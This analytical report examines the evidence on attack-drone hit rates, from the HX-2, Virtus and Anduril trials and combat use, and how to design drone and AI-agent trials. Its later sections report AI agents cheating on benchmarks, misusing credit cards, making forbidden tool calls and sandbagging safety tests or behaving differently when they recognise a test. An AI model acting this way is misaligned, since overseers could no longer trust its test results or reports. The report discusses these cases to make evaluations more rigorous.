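Munster and Donbas together had 31 launches and nine misses, and all nine misses were among the 14 launches in Donbas. If a miss were equally likely in both places, chance would produce a split this extreme about once in 10,000 times (2,002 of the 20,160,075 ways to place nine misses among 31 launches). The gap between Donbas and Lithuania is smaller, but a split at least that uneven would still happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

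The first calculation assumes 17 launches at Munster, the least certain number in the table. If Helsing needed 25 launches for its 17 hits, chance would produce a gap at least as large about 9% of the time. The evidence that combat was harder would then come mainly from the Lithuanian trial.

Helsing argued that only a "low double-digit" number of HX-2s had flown at the front, too few for reliable conclusions. This is a fair objection to treating 36% as the drone's true hit rate, since any rate from 13% to 65% fits the data, but 14 missions are enough to reject a rate near 100%. If the true rate were 95%, the chance of five or fewer hits in 14 missions would be about three in a billion. Helsing also cites its trial results as proof of reliability, although the trials with known counts were hardly larger than this sample.

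Virtus's four misses in October are limited evidence about its true hit rate. A drone that hits half the time has a 1 in 16 chance of missing four times in a row, so Virtus's rate could easily have been near 50%. It could hardly have been 90%, because the chance of four straight misses would then be only 1 in 10,000. If Breuer's figure is right for Virtus, either Stark improved the drone before the later tests or those tests were easier.

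Virtus made only two attempts at Munster, and both missed. But if the HX-2 really hit on all 17 attempts there, two equally good drones would have produced that split only once in 171 times. The comparison is fair only if both drones attacked similar targets from similar distances.

### What Ukrainian crews have said since

DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) followed an HX-2 crew near Pokrovsk in March. The motor did not start on the first launch attempt. The drone took off on the second, but clouds made navigation difficult and the crew aborted the flight. The crew hit a truck on the next deployment, after the reporter had left, and showed DW footage of the strike from a reconnaissance drone.

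The hit rate for these missions depends on what counts as an attempt. It is one in three if every attempted launch counts, one in two if only flights count, and one in one if only completed attacks count. All three are defensible, but soldiers who need to stop a convoy care most about the first. The earlier Ukrainian figures have the same problem. If only 25% of drones got off the ground, and the 14 deployments included only drones that did, about 9% of all attempts would have reached a target. Nobody has shown that the two figures describe the same drones, so the true share could be much higher.

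The crew's commander told DW that the HX-2 was fast and hard to shoot down but, like most drones, vulnerable to electronic warfare. The soldiers had found other faults they did not want to make public. Their unit's senior sergeant said that Helsing's older drone, the HF-1, had also done badly at first but, after the company made changes, now hit more than 50% of its targets in the area. Helsing did not answer DW's question about the HX-2's current hit rate.

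Other accounts are more favourable. DraftIDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine* reports that soldiers of Ukraine's 59th Brigade said about 80% of the HX-2s they launched hit their targets. The claim comes from a film by UNITED24 Media, which the Ukrainian state owns, and Ukraine has an incentive to praise weapons that Germany pays for. The figure also excludes drones that fail to launch. Still, 80% is well above the interval for the 14 earlier missions, so if it is roughly accurate, the drone or its crews have improved.

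In October 2026 an unnamed industry source told the defence publisher Janes that Ukrainian forces had flown thousands of missions with Helsing's HX-2 in a year, and that some units praised its ability to hit targets near Donetsk where Russia jams Starlink. *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (Rozouvan, 2026) also reports Helsing's claim of a "100% strike rate" in three weeks of tests in Portugal, which included moving targets and complete loss of satellite navigation. *Альтернатива Starlink или маркетинговый ход* (24 Канал, 2026) reports that analysts at Defense Express cautioned that the Ukrainian claims were hard to verify independently.

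If crews really have flown thousands of missions, their records would be far more informative than any trial so far. With 2,000 missions, the standard error of the estimated success rate would be about one percentage point. Ukraine has sound military reasons for keeping such records secret, but it could share them confidentially with governments that buy the drone.

### Explaining the difference

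The evidence only partly supports jamming, the obvious explanation for poor results in Ukraine. According to the leaked information, the system itself caused most of the losses, and the HX-2 hit 15 times out of 17 under jamming in Lithuania. But an unstable video link may be a symptom of jamming that the crew did not recognise. An exercise also cannot fully reproduce an enemy who studies a drone and changes tactics. Helsing told DW that it was still adapting the HX-2 to Russia's constantly changing electronic warfare.

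Even without jamming, the radio signal carrying the video is one-sixteenth as strong at 40 km as at 10 km, and hills or trees weaken it further. DW's crew planned to fly several dozen kilometres into occupied territory. If the trials involved much shorter distances, a video link that worked perfectly at Munster could have failed in Donbas. Publishing the distance of each attack would help test this explanation.

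Poor operator training is a less convincing explanation. In Kenya, Scottish infantry flew every HX-2 mission except the first, according to Molinelli. Helsing staff worked with Ukrainian soldiers during the front-line tests. Stark didn't let soldiers operate Virtus in Kenya, so they didn't cause its two misses there. Stress and danger could still make trained crews less accurate in combat.

**Different hardware.** Helsing may have improved the HX-2 between the Donbas missions and the Lithuanian trial, in which case the 36% is out of date. But the poor Ukrainian results seem to date from 2025, about the same time as the Munster trial, so improvement over time does not explain the gap between those results unless the two groups used different versions. Bloomberg's report of missing AI components suggests they may have, and Politico could not tell whether Germany was buying the same version.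 Helsing refused to discuss the differences, citing confidentiality.

The leaked results may have been selected, since several people had an interest in what the public heard. The Munster results leaked while Stark's provisional contract still depended on further trials, and the Donbas figure appeared weeks before the German parliament was due to vote. A leaker with many batches of results can pick the worst. If the true hit rate were 60%, a single batch of 14 would contain five or fewer hits about 6% of the time, but at least one of ten such batches would do so about 45% of the time.

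Helsing's reply makes this unlikely, because a low double-digit total number of missions is too small for ten batches. Even if crews had flown 30 missions by then and the other 16 had all succeeded, the overall success rate would have been 70%.

The most likely explanation for the HX-2's worse results in combat is therefore a combination of immature hardware, longer or noisier radio links, and trials that counted only the attacks themselves. The drone probably performs better in combat now than it did in those 14 missions, but nobody has published evidence that it comes close to its test-range results.

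### Anduril and the case for failing often

The American company Anduril, like Stark, has defended failed tests as part of development. In November 2025 a US Air Force aircraft released one of Anduril's Altius drones over Florida, and the drone dived 8,000 feet into the ground. A second Altius spiralled to earth in a separate test soon afterwards, according to OODA Loop's *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*, which carries part of a Reuters report.

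*The Wall Street Journal* described other failures the same week. More than a dozen of Anduril's drone boats failed during a Navy exercise in May, and sailors warned that people could be killed. A mechanical fault damaged the engine of the company's unmanned fighter jet on the ground, and a test of its counter-drone system started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. In Ukraine, soldiers of the SBU security service stopped using Anduril's Altius drones in 2024 after finding that they crashed and missed their targets, according to TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports*.

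Britain's defence ministry, by contrast, said that the Ukrainian Navy was satisfied with the Altius (DroneXL, 2025). The navy and the SBU may have had different experiences, but neither has published a hit rate.

Anduril responded to reports of failed tests by saying that "we do fail … a lot", and argued that journalists had picked a few incidents from thousands of tests a year (Chomsky, *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*). In one Altius trial, engineers found a software fault in the launch tube, fixed it, and flew the drone successfully two days later. The company admitted that its drones had struggled early in the war in Ukraine, when jamming left many drones with hit rates of 10% to 15%. It said it then redesigned its Ghost reconnaissance drone with help from Ukrainian soldiers, and that the new version passed US government electronic warfare tests.

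This argument has considerable merit. A company that makes its tests harder as its weapon improves will keep failing, so a count of crashes is a poor measure of the weapon's current quality. Failures also look worse at companies that test in front of outsiders. One of Resilience Media's sources noted that an established arms manufacturer might have the same problems in private. Reputations can change quickly when they depend on which failures become public. In October 2025, DroneXL (2025) contrasted Stark's four misses with Anduril, a company that "actually delivers". Less than a month later, the same site reported the crashes of Anduril's Altius drones.

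But the argument holds only if the company finds the cause and then repeats the test often enough to show that the fault is gone. If a fault ruins one launch in five, the next launch has an 80% chance of succeeding even if the engineers have fixed nothing. They would need 14 successful launches in a row before the chance of such a run without a fix fell below 5%. Anduril's "two days later" flight is promising, but a buyer should ask about the flights after that.

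The company's advertising also has to match the state of its product. Stark's website advertised that Virtus could hit targets 100 km away, and its chief executive told German television shortly before the October trials that the drone was reportedly "among the top performers". A company can crash a prototype and still be developing it honestly, but it can't honestly tell customers that the prototype is one of the best weapons available. It also can't fairly present hits in a trial as proof of reliability and misses in the same kind of trial as just part of learning.

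The argument is weakest once soldiers depend on the weapon. Ukrainian contacts told Resilience Media that crews may have to choose between equipment they know to be about 80% effective and something new, and that people can die if the new equipment is worse. Anduril may have learned a great deal from the Altius drones that missed in Ukraine, but the SBU's soldiers bore the consequences of those misses.

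Buyers can catch more failures before combat if they place large orders only after a weapon passes its tests. According to Großwald, the German parliament allowed series purchases of loitering munitions only after they pass qualification, so the firm orders so far cover only the munitions needed for testing. The US Army, in contrast, was already producing the Sergeant York gun when the gun's decisive tests began. Under the German terms, Stark's drone could miss four times, and the company could fix it and test it again before any German soldier had to rely on it.

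## How should a trial be designed so that its result means something?

Suppose an army wants to test an attack drone whose maker says it hits vehicles at least 90% of the time. A drone that hits less often than that should have little chance of passing the trial, and one that hits well above that rate should have a good chance. Most of the decisions that determine those chances come before the first launch.

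### Planning the trial

The designer should begin by writing down the claim and the pass mark, including which version of the drone is on trial, what counts as a hit and when an attempt begins. Researchers call this preregistration. Without it, the maker can decide after a failed launch that it didn't count as an attempt, or an army that wants the drone can lower the pass mark. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises AI evaluators to also write and approve a draft report of the results before they start setting up the model. A draft with blanks for the numbers makes it harder to change the question later.

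Someone other than the maker should choose the targets, because the maker knows where its drone works best and could pick targets to suit it. The maker should be allowed to object to an unfair target before the trial, but not after the drone has missed it.

Trial conditions should match how the army plans to use the drone. If the army expects to attack moving trucks 30 km away under jamming, hits on parked trucks at 5 km are weak evidence. The Pentagon operational test office's *FY 2015 Annual Report* (DOT&E, 2016) says that realistic tests again found problems that earlier testing had missed. Only nine of the 24 systems tested that year met their reliability requirements, although testers could not assess some of the others.

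The trial also needs an opponent who tries to make the drone miss, for example with jammers or decoys. Without one, the army learns only how the drone performs against an enemy who does not react. The designer should report launches made against this opponent separately, because the hit rate in the worst conditions anyone could devise is not the hit rate in ordinary use. DOT&E's *Best Practices for Assessing the Statistical Adequacy of Experimental Designs* (2013) calls a test made up only of the most stressful cases "a risky approach". Testers may find problems that way, but they can't tell which of several difficulties caused a failure, or predict performance in other conditions.

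Finally, the designer needs a baseline. Hitting 27 trucks out of 30 is impressive if the army's existing weapon hits 15, and much less so if it hits 28 at half the price. The comparison is fairest when both weapons are tested on the same targets in the same conditions.

### Running and scoring it

In a trial, ordinary soldiers should operate the drone after ordinary training. The manufacturer's expert crew may work around confusing controls without noticing the problem, and the army would then discover it in combat.

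The people who score the launches should not know which weapon they are scoring. A scorer who hopes the new drone will succeed may be generous about an ambiguous result, such as a near miss that damaged a truck's tyres. Blind scoring is easier for written work. First Proof's referees, for example, graded mathematical proofs without knowing which AI system had written them. For weapons, scorers can sometimes work from photographs of the damage.

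Testers should record every attempt, including failed launches. Masters and colleagues propose a standard format for AI agents, the "rollout card", which keeps the full record of each run, the rule used to score the runs, and a list of what the score left out. They applied it to records that other researchers had published. In one safety test, 20.6% of the agent responses certified as safe included forbidden tool calls, which nobody could have found from the published score.

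The army should also commit to publishing the result whatever it is. A well-designed trial might give a drone that is not quite good enough a 5% chance of passing. If the maker can pay for ten such trials and publish only the best, the chance of a published pass rises to 40%.

### How many launches?

In *Binomial Distribution* (2010), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, the statistician Joseph Collins calculates that showing a success rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence takes 29 successes in 29 trials, or 45 in 46. A drone with a true hit rate of exactly 90% would hit 29 times in a row with probability 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%, and a worse drone would do so less often. With 28 launches the probability is 5.2%, just above the 5% limit for 95% confidence. The report's summary mistakenly swaps the two percentages, but showing a 95% success rate with 90% confidence would take 45 successes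 in a row.

This plan reliably rejects bad drones, but it also rejects most good ones. A drone that hits 95% of the time has only a 23% chance (0.95²⁹) of hitting on all 29 launches. DOT&E's *Reliability Test Planning* calls the probability of accepting a bad system the consumer's risk and the probability of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. All the plans below keep the consumer's risk under 5%, and the producer's risk falls as the number of launches rises.

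| Launches | Misses allowed | A 90% drone passes | A 95% drone passes | A 99% drone passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 4.7% | 23% | 75% |
| 46 | 1 | 4.8% | 32% | 92% |
| 61 | 2 | 4.9% | 41% | 98% |
| 103 | 5 | 4.8% | 59% | almost 100% |
| 179 | 11 | 4.9% | 81% | almost 100% |

A maker whose drone hits its target 95% of the time should want a long trial, even though it gives the drone more chances to miss. A maker confident of a 99% hit rate can accept a short one.

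If the army can afford only 29 launches, it can still reduce the producer's risk by allowing two misses. The 95% drone then passes 82% of the time, but the 90% drone passes 43% of the time. A drone that hits only 80% of the time would pass about 5% of the time, so the plan effectively tests whether the hit rate is above 80%. The army may accept that for a cheap drone it can launch in pairs, but not for an interceptor that gets one chance to protect a city. DOT&E sets no default level of risk and expects each programme to justify its own.

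A failure under the strictest plan is also hard to interpret. The 95% drone fails it 77% of the time and the 90% drone fails it 95% of the time. A failure is therefore only about 1.2 times as likely with the 90% drone, which barely distinguishes the two. The army could fairly announce that the trial had not shown the drone to reach 90%, but not that it had shown the drone to be worse than that.

### Spreading the launches across conditions

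The calculations above depend only on the number of launches, so an army could meet the required number by launching 29 drones at the same parked truck on the same sunny morning. For this reason, DOT&E's 2013 memorandum describes a single test of the overall success rate as generally the wrong way to decide the size of an operational test. It makes exceptions where testers cannot vary the conditions or where a system must meet a threshold to be acceptable.

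An average can also hide the most useful result. DOT&E's 2015 report describes a system that scored 100% in one set of conditions and 0% in another. Testers reported it as 50% effective, but soldiers needed to know which conditions to avoid.

Design of experiments is a statistical method for choosing which conditions to test together. Suppose the army has 32 launches and wants to test the effects of distance (10 or 30 km), jamming (off or on) and the target (parked or moving). These make eight combinations, and the army can launch four drones in each. It can then compare 16 jammed launches with 16 unjammed ones, and use the same 32 launches to compare the distances and the targets. If it instead made 16 launches in the easiest conditions and 16 more for each of the three changes on its own, it would need 64 launches for comparisons of the same size.

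Changing one thing at a time would also miss faults that appear only when two conditions combine. Suppose the drone hits 95% of the time, but only 25% of the time when the target is distant and there is jamming. The one-at-a-time trial never combines the two, so the drone would look excellent. The 32-launch design includes eight launches at distant targets with jamming, and about six of those would probably miss.

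The overall score still depends on how the army mixes the conditions. This drone would hit about 78% of the time in the 32-launch trial, where a quarter of the launches are both distant and jammed. If only a tenth of real missions are like that, it would hit 88% of the time in use. The designer should therefore weight the results by how often each combination of conditions is expected in real missions. DOT&E's *Design of Experiments* notes that standard designs assume a random order of runs. If all the jammed launches came last, the crew's growing experience could hide some of the effect of the jamming.

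Small trials can detect only large differences, even with a good design. If the drone hits 15 times out of 16 without jamming and nine out of 16 with it, a gap that large would occur by chance about 4% of the time even if jamming had no effect. A precision-weapon example accompanying DOT&E's *Design of Experiments* spreads 60 runs across four factors. This design has a 98% chance of detecting a substantial effect of the target's manoeuvring, but only a 51.5% chance of detecting an effect of the same size from the height of the sun. The planners accepted the lower chance because they had divided the sun's height into five levels and did not expect all of them to matter.

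That example also saves money, because the weapon stays attached to the aircraft in all 60 runs and only four further runs release it. This is a reasonable way to test how well the weapon finds targets, but four releases are far too few to estimate how often it hits them.

### Testing a language-model agent

A company that wants to test whether an AI agent can reconcile its monthly accounts will find that guidance on such tests is recent and incomplete. NIST's January 2026 draft covers both language models and agents, while the International Network's July 2026 guidance leaves problems specific to agents to other documents. In August 2026, NIST also published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a four-stage method that organisations can use to design tests for their own needs.

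The company can draw hidden tasks from its own archive. Old accounts match the intended use, and no model should have seen them if the company has kept them private. An accountant should check the answers first, because even published benchmarks contain many errors. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that faults in tasks and grading could misstate agents' performance by up to 100% in relative terms.

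Each agent should have the same limits on money, time and attempts. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) calls for evaluators to disclose retries and human help, and to test several prompts and random seeds without picking out the best run. The company should also fix the amount of reasoning in advance, since more reasoning is not always better. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, and greater reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of the runs where they compared it.

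Repeated runs show how consistent an agent is, but they are a poor substitute for more tasks. Suppose the company can do 100 runs, and the agent always solves half of all possible tasks and never solves the rest. One run on each of 100 tasks gives a standard error of five points. Five runs on each of 20 tasks gives 11 points, because the four extra runs per task only repeat the first result. NIST's report AI 800-3 recommends statistical models that separate differences between tasks from other variation. A sensible compromise is to run most tasks once and repeat a random sample of them.

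The variety of tasks can matter more than their number. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimated how reliably benchmarks rank models, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Even an infinite number of similar tasks would have improved reliability by only about 0.10. Keeping the number of tasks the same but spreading them over nine different benchmarks raised it from about 0.44 to 0.75. The drone trial supports much the same conclusion. However, a company that needs only an accounting agent has no reason to test it on web browsing.

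The company should run the agents on both a standard harness and one tailored to each model, but base its purchase on the results from the harness it will use. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* found that changing the harness can alter which tasks a model solves even when its total score stays the same. The International Network allows evaluators to adjust prompts to suit a model, but wants all models scored by the same rules. If another language model does the scoring, evaluators should check a representative sample of its decisions against human ones.

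Someone also has to read the logs. Kapoor and Stroebl found agents searching for a benchmark online instead of solving its tasks, and misusing credit cards while booking flights. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post for NIST, Hamin and Edelman warn that spot checks may miss infrequent cheating. If an agent cheats in 2% of runs, a person who reads 30 logs at random has a 55% chance of seeing no cheating. Hamin and Edelman suggest using AI tools to search all the logs.

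### Cost, secrecy and constant change

Cost, the most obvious objection to such trials, is less of a problem for AI agents than for weapons. Kapoor and Stroebl spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or less than $2 each. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) put the cost of a larger set of results from the same project at about $46,000 for 242 evaluations, or $190 for each agent on each benchmark. Those figures cover only model usage fees, and paying experts to write and check the tasks may cost far more.

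An army can save drones by stopping a trial early. Under the 29-launch plan, a drone fails at its first miss, so one that hits half the time would need only two launches on average. The army can also shorten a trial by using earlier test data. In one of DOT&E's examples, a conventional plan that allows one failure takes 7,780 miles of driving and has a 58% chance of rejecting a good system. A plan that includes earlier results takes 2,940 miles and reduces that chance to 5%, with the same consumer's risk. But the army has to decide beforehand which earlier data are relevant and how to score the failures in them. DOT&E warns against simply pooling the results, because earlier tests were often easier.

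Secrecy can justify withholding some details of a trial, but seldom all of them. An enemy could exploit the conditions in which a drone fails, but the army could still publish the number of launches and hits and let an independent body see the rest. It could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the plan before the trial, as Anthropic did for the flaws that Mythos Preview found. AI testers have to keep their tasks secret too, but they can release them once they have written replacements. Masters and colleagues' format allows for omissions, since it records what the publisher left out and why.

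A full trial can establish how one fixed version of a system performs, and smaller trials can check each update, even though developers also object that their systems change faster than anyone can test them. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) states that autonomous systems need repeated evaluation as their abilities grow. Suppose an army launches five drones after every update and investigates if two or more miss. It would investigate 81% of the time if the update had reduced the hit rate to 50%, and only 8% of the time if the rate was still 90%. Five launches would usually fail to reveal a smaller decline, such as from 90% to 80%.

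Testers can sometimes also show that an update helped. In a trial of new sonar software, they ran the usual tests at sea and added laboratory tests of how well operators could detect targets. According to DOT&E's 2015 report, this allowed them to show that the new version was better than the old one in all operating conditions.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently when a task looks like a test. The International Network advises evaluators to report any case where a model's output mentions being tested. A model may also detect a test without mentioning it, and researchers do not yet have a reliable way to measure how often that happens. Apollo Research has urged NIST to support work on the problem. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* notes that the latest International AI Safety Report cites evidence of some models deliberately underperforming in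 safety tests.

Running more trials does not correct for an agent behaving differently when it recognises a test. Suppose an agent takes forbidden shortcuts in 10% of ordinary jobs but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of the test tasks, testers will measure a rate of 2%. With 10,000 tasks, the standard error would be only 0.14 percentage points, but the measured rate would still be a fifth of the rate in ordinary use.

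High scores are easier to trust than low ones. If a model correctly reconciles a set of difficult accounts without having seen the answers or exploited the grader, it can do the task, whether or not it knew it was being tested. A low score on a dangerous skill may mean that the model lacks the skill or that it held back. Good behaviour is the hardest result to trust, because the model may have behaved well because it recognised the test.

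Real past jobs, run in the company's normal software, contain fewer clues that the model is being tested than invented jobs do. Testers can also give a model the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test. The ordinary score is suspect if the model's behaviour changes, but if it doesn't, the model may be consistent or may have recognised both versions as tests. The company should therefore keep checking a sample of the agent's work after it starts using the agent for real jobs.

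### Which conditions can be relaxed?

Few trials need every precaution. The table suggests what to keep and what to give up for five common purposes.

| Purpose | Most important conditions | What the designer can relax |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a system can do something | A genuine success that outsiders can check | Pass mark, baseline, ordinary operators, many trials |
| Find faults during development | Difficult conditions, a record of every attempt | Outside choice of tasks, blind scoring, publication |
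| Choose between two products | Same tasks and budget, conditions from intended use, blind scoring | Pass mark, and the opponent if the product won't face one |
| Look for a dangerous ability in an AI model | Tailored harness, large budget, expert operators | Ordinary operators, typical conditions |
| Decide whether to rely on a system when failures are costly | All of them | Full publication, if an independent body sees the records |

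Using expert operators is a flaw in a trial of a product for ordinary users, but it helps in a search for dangerous abilities, because a determined attacker may be an expert. Similarly, engineers who are still looking for faults can choose their own tasks, as long as nobody later presents their results as proof that the system is ready.

When money is short, the designer should cut the number of launches before cutting the written plan or the record of attempts, which cost very little. If an army knows it has seen every launch in a ten-launch trial, and nine hit, it can decide whether that is good enough or pay for more launches.
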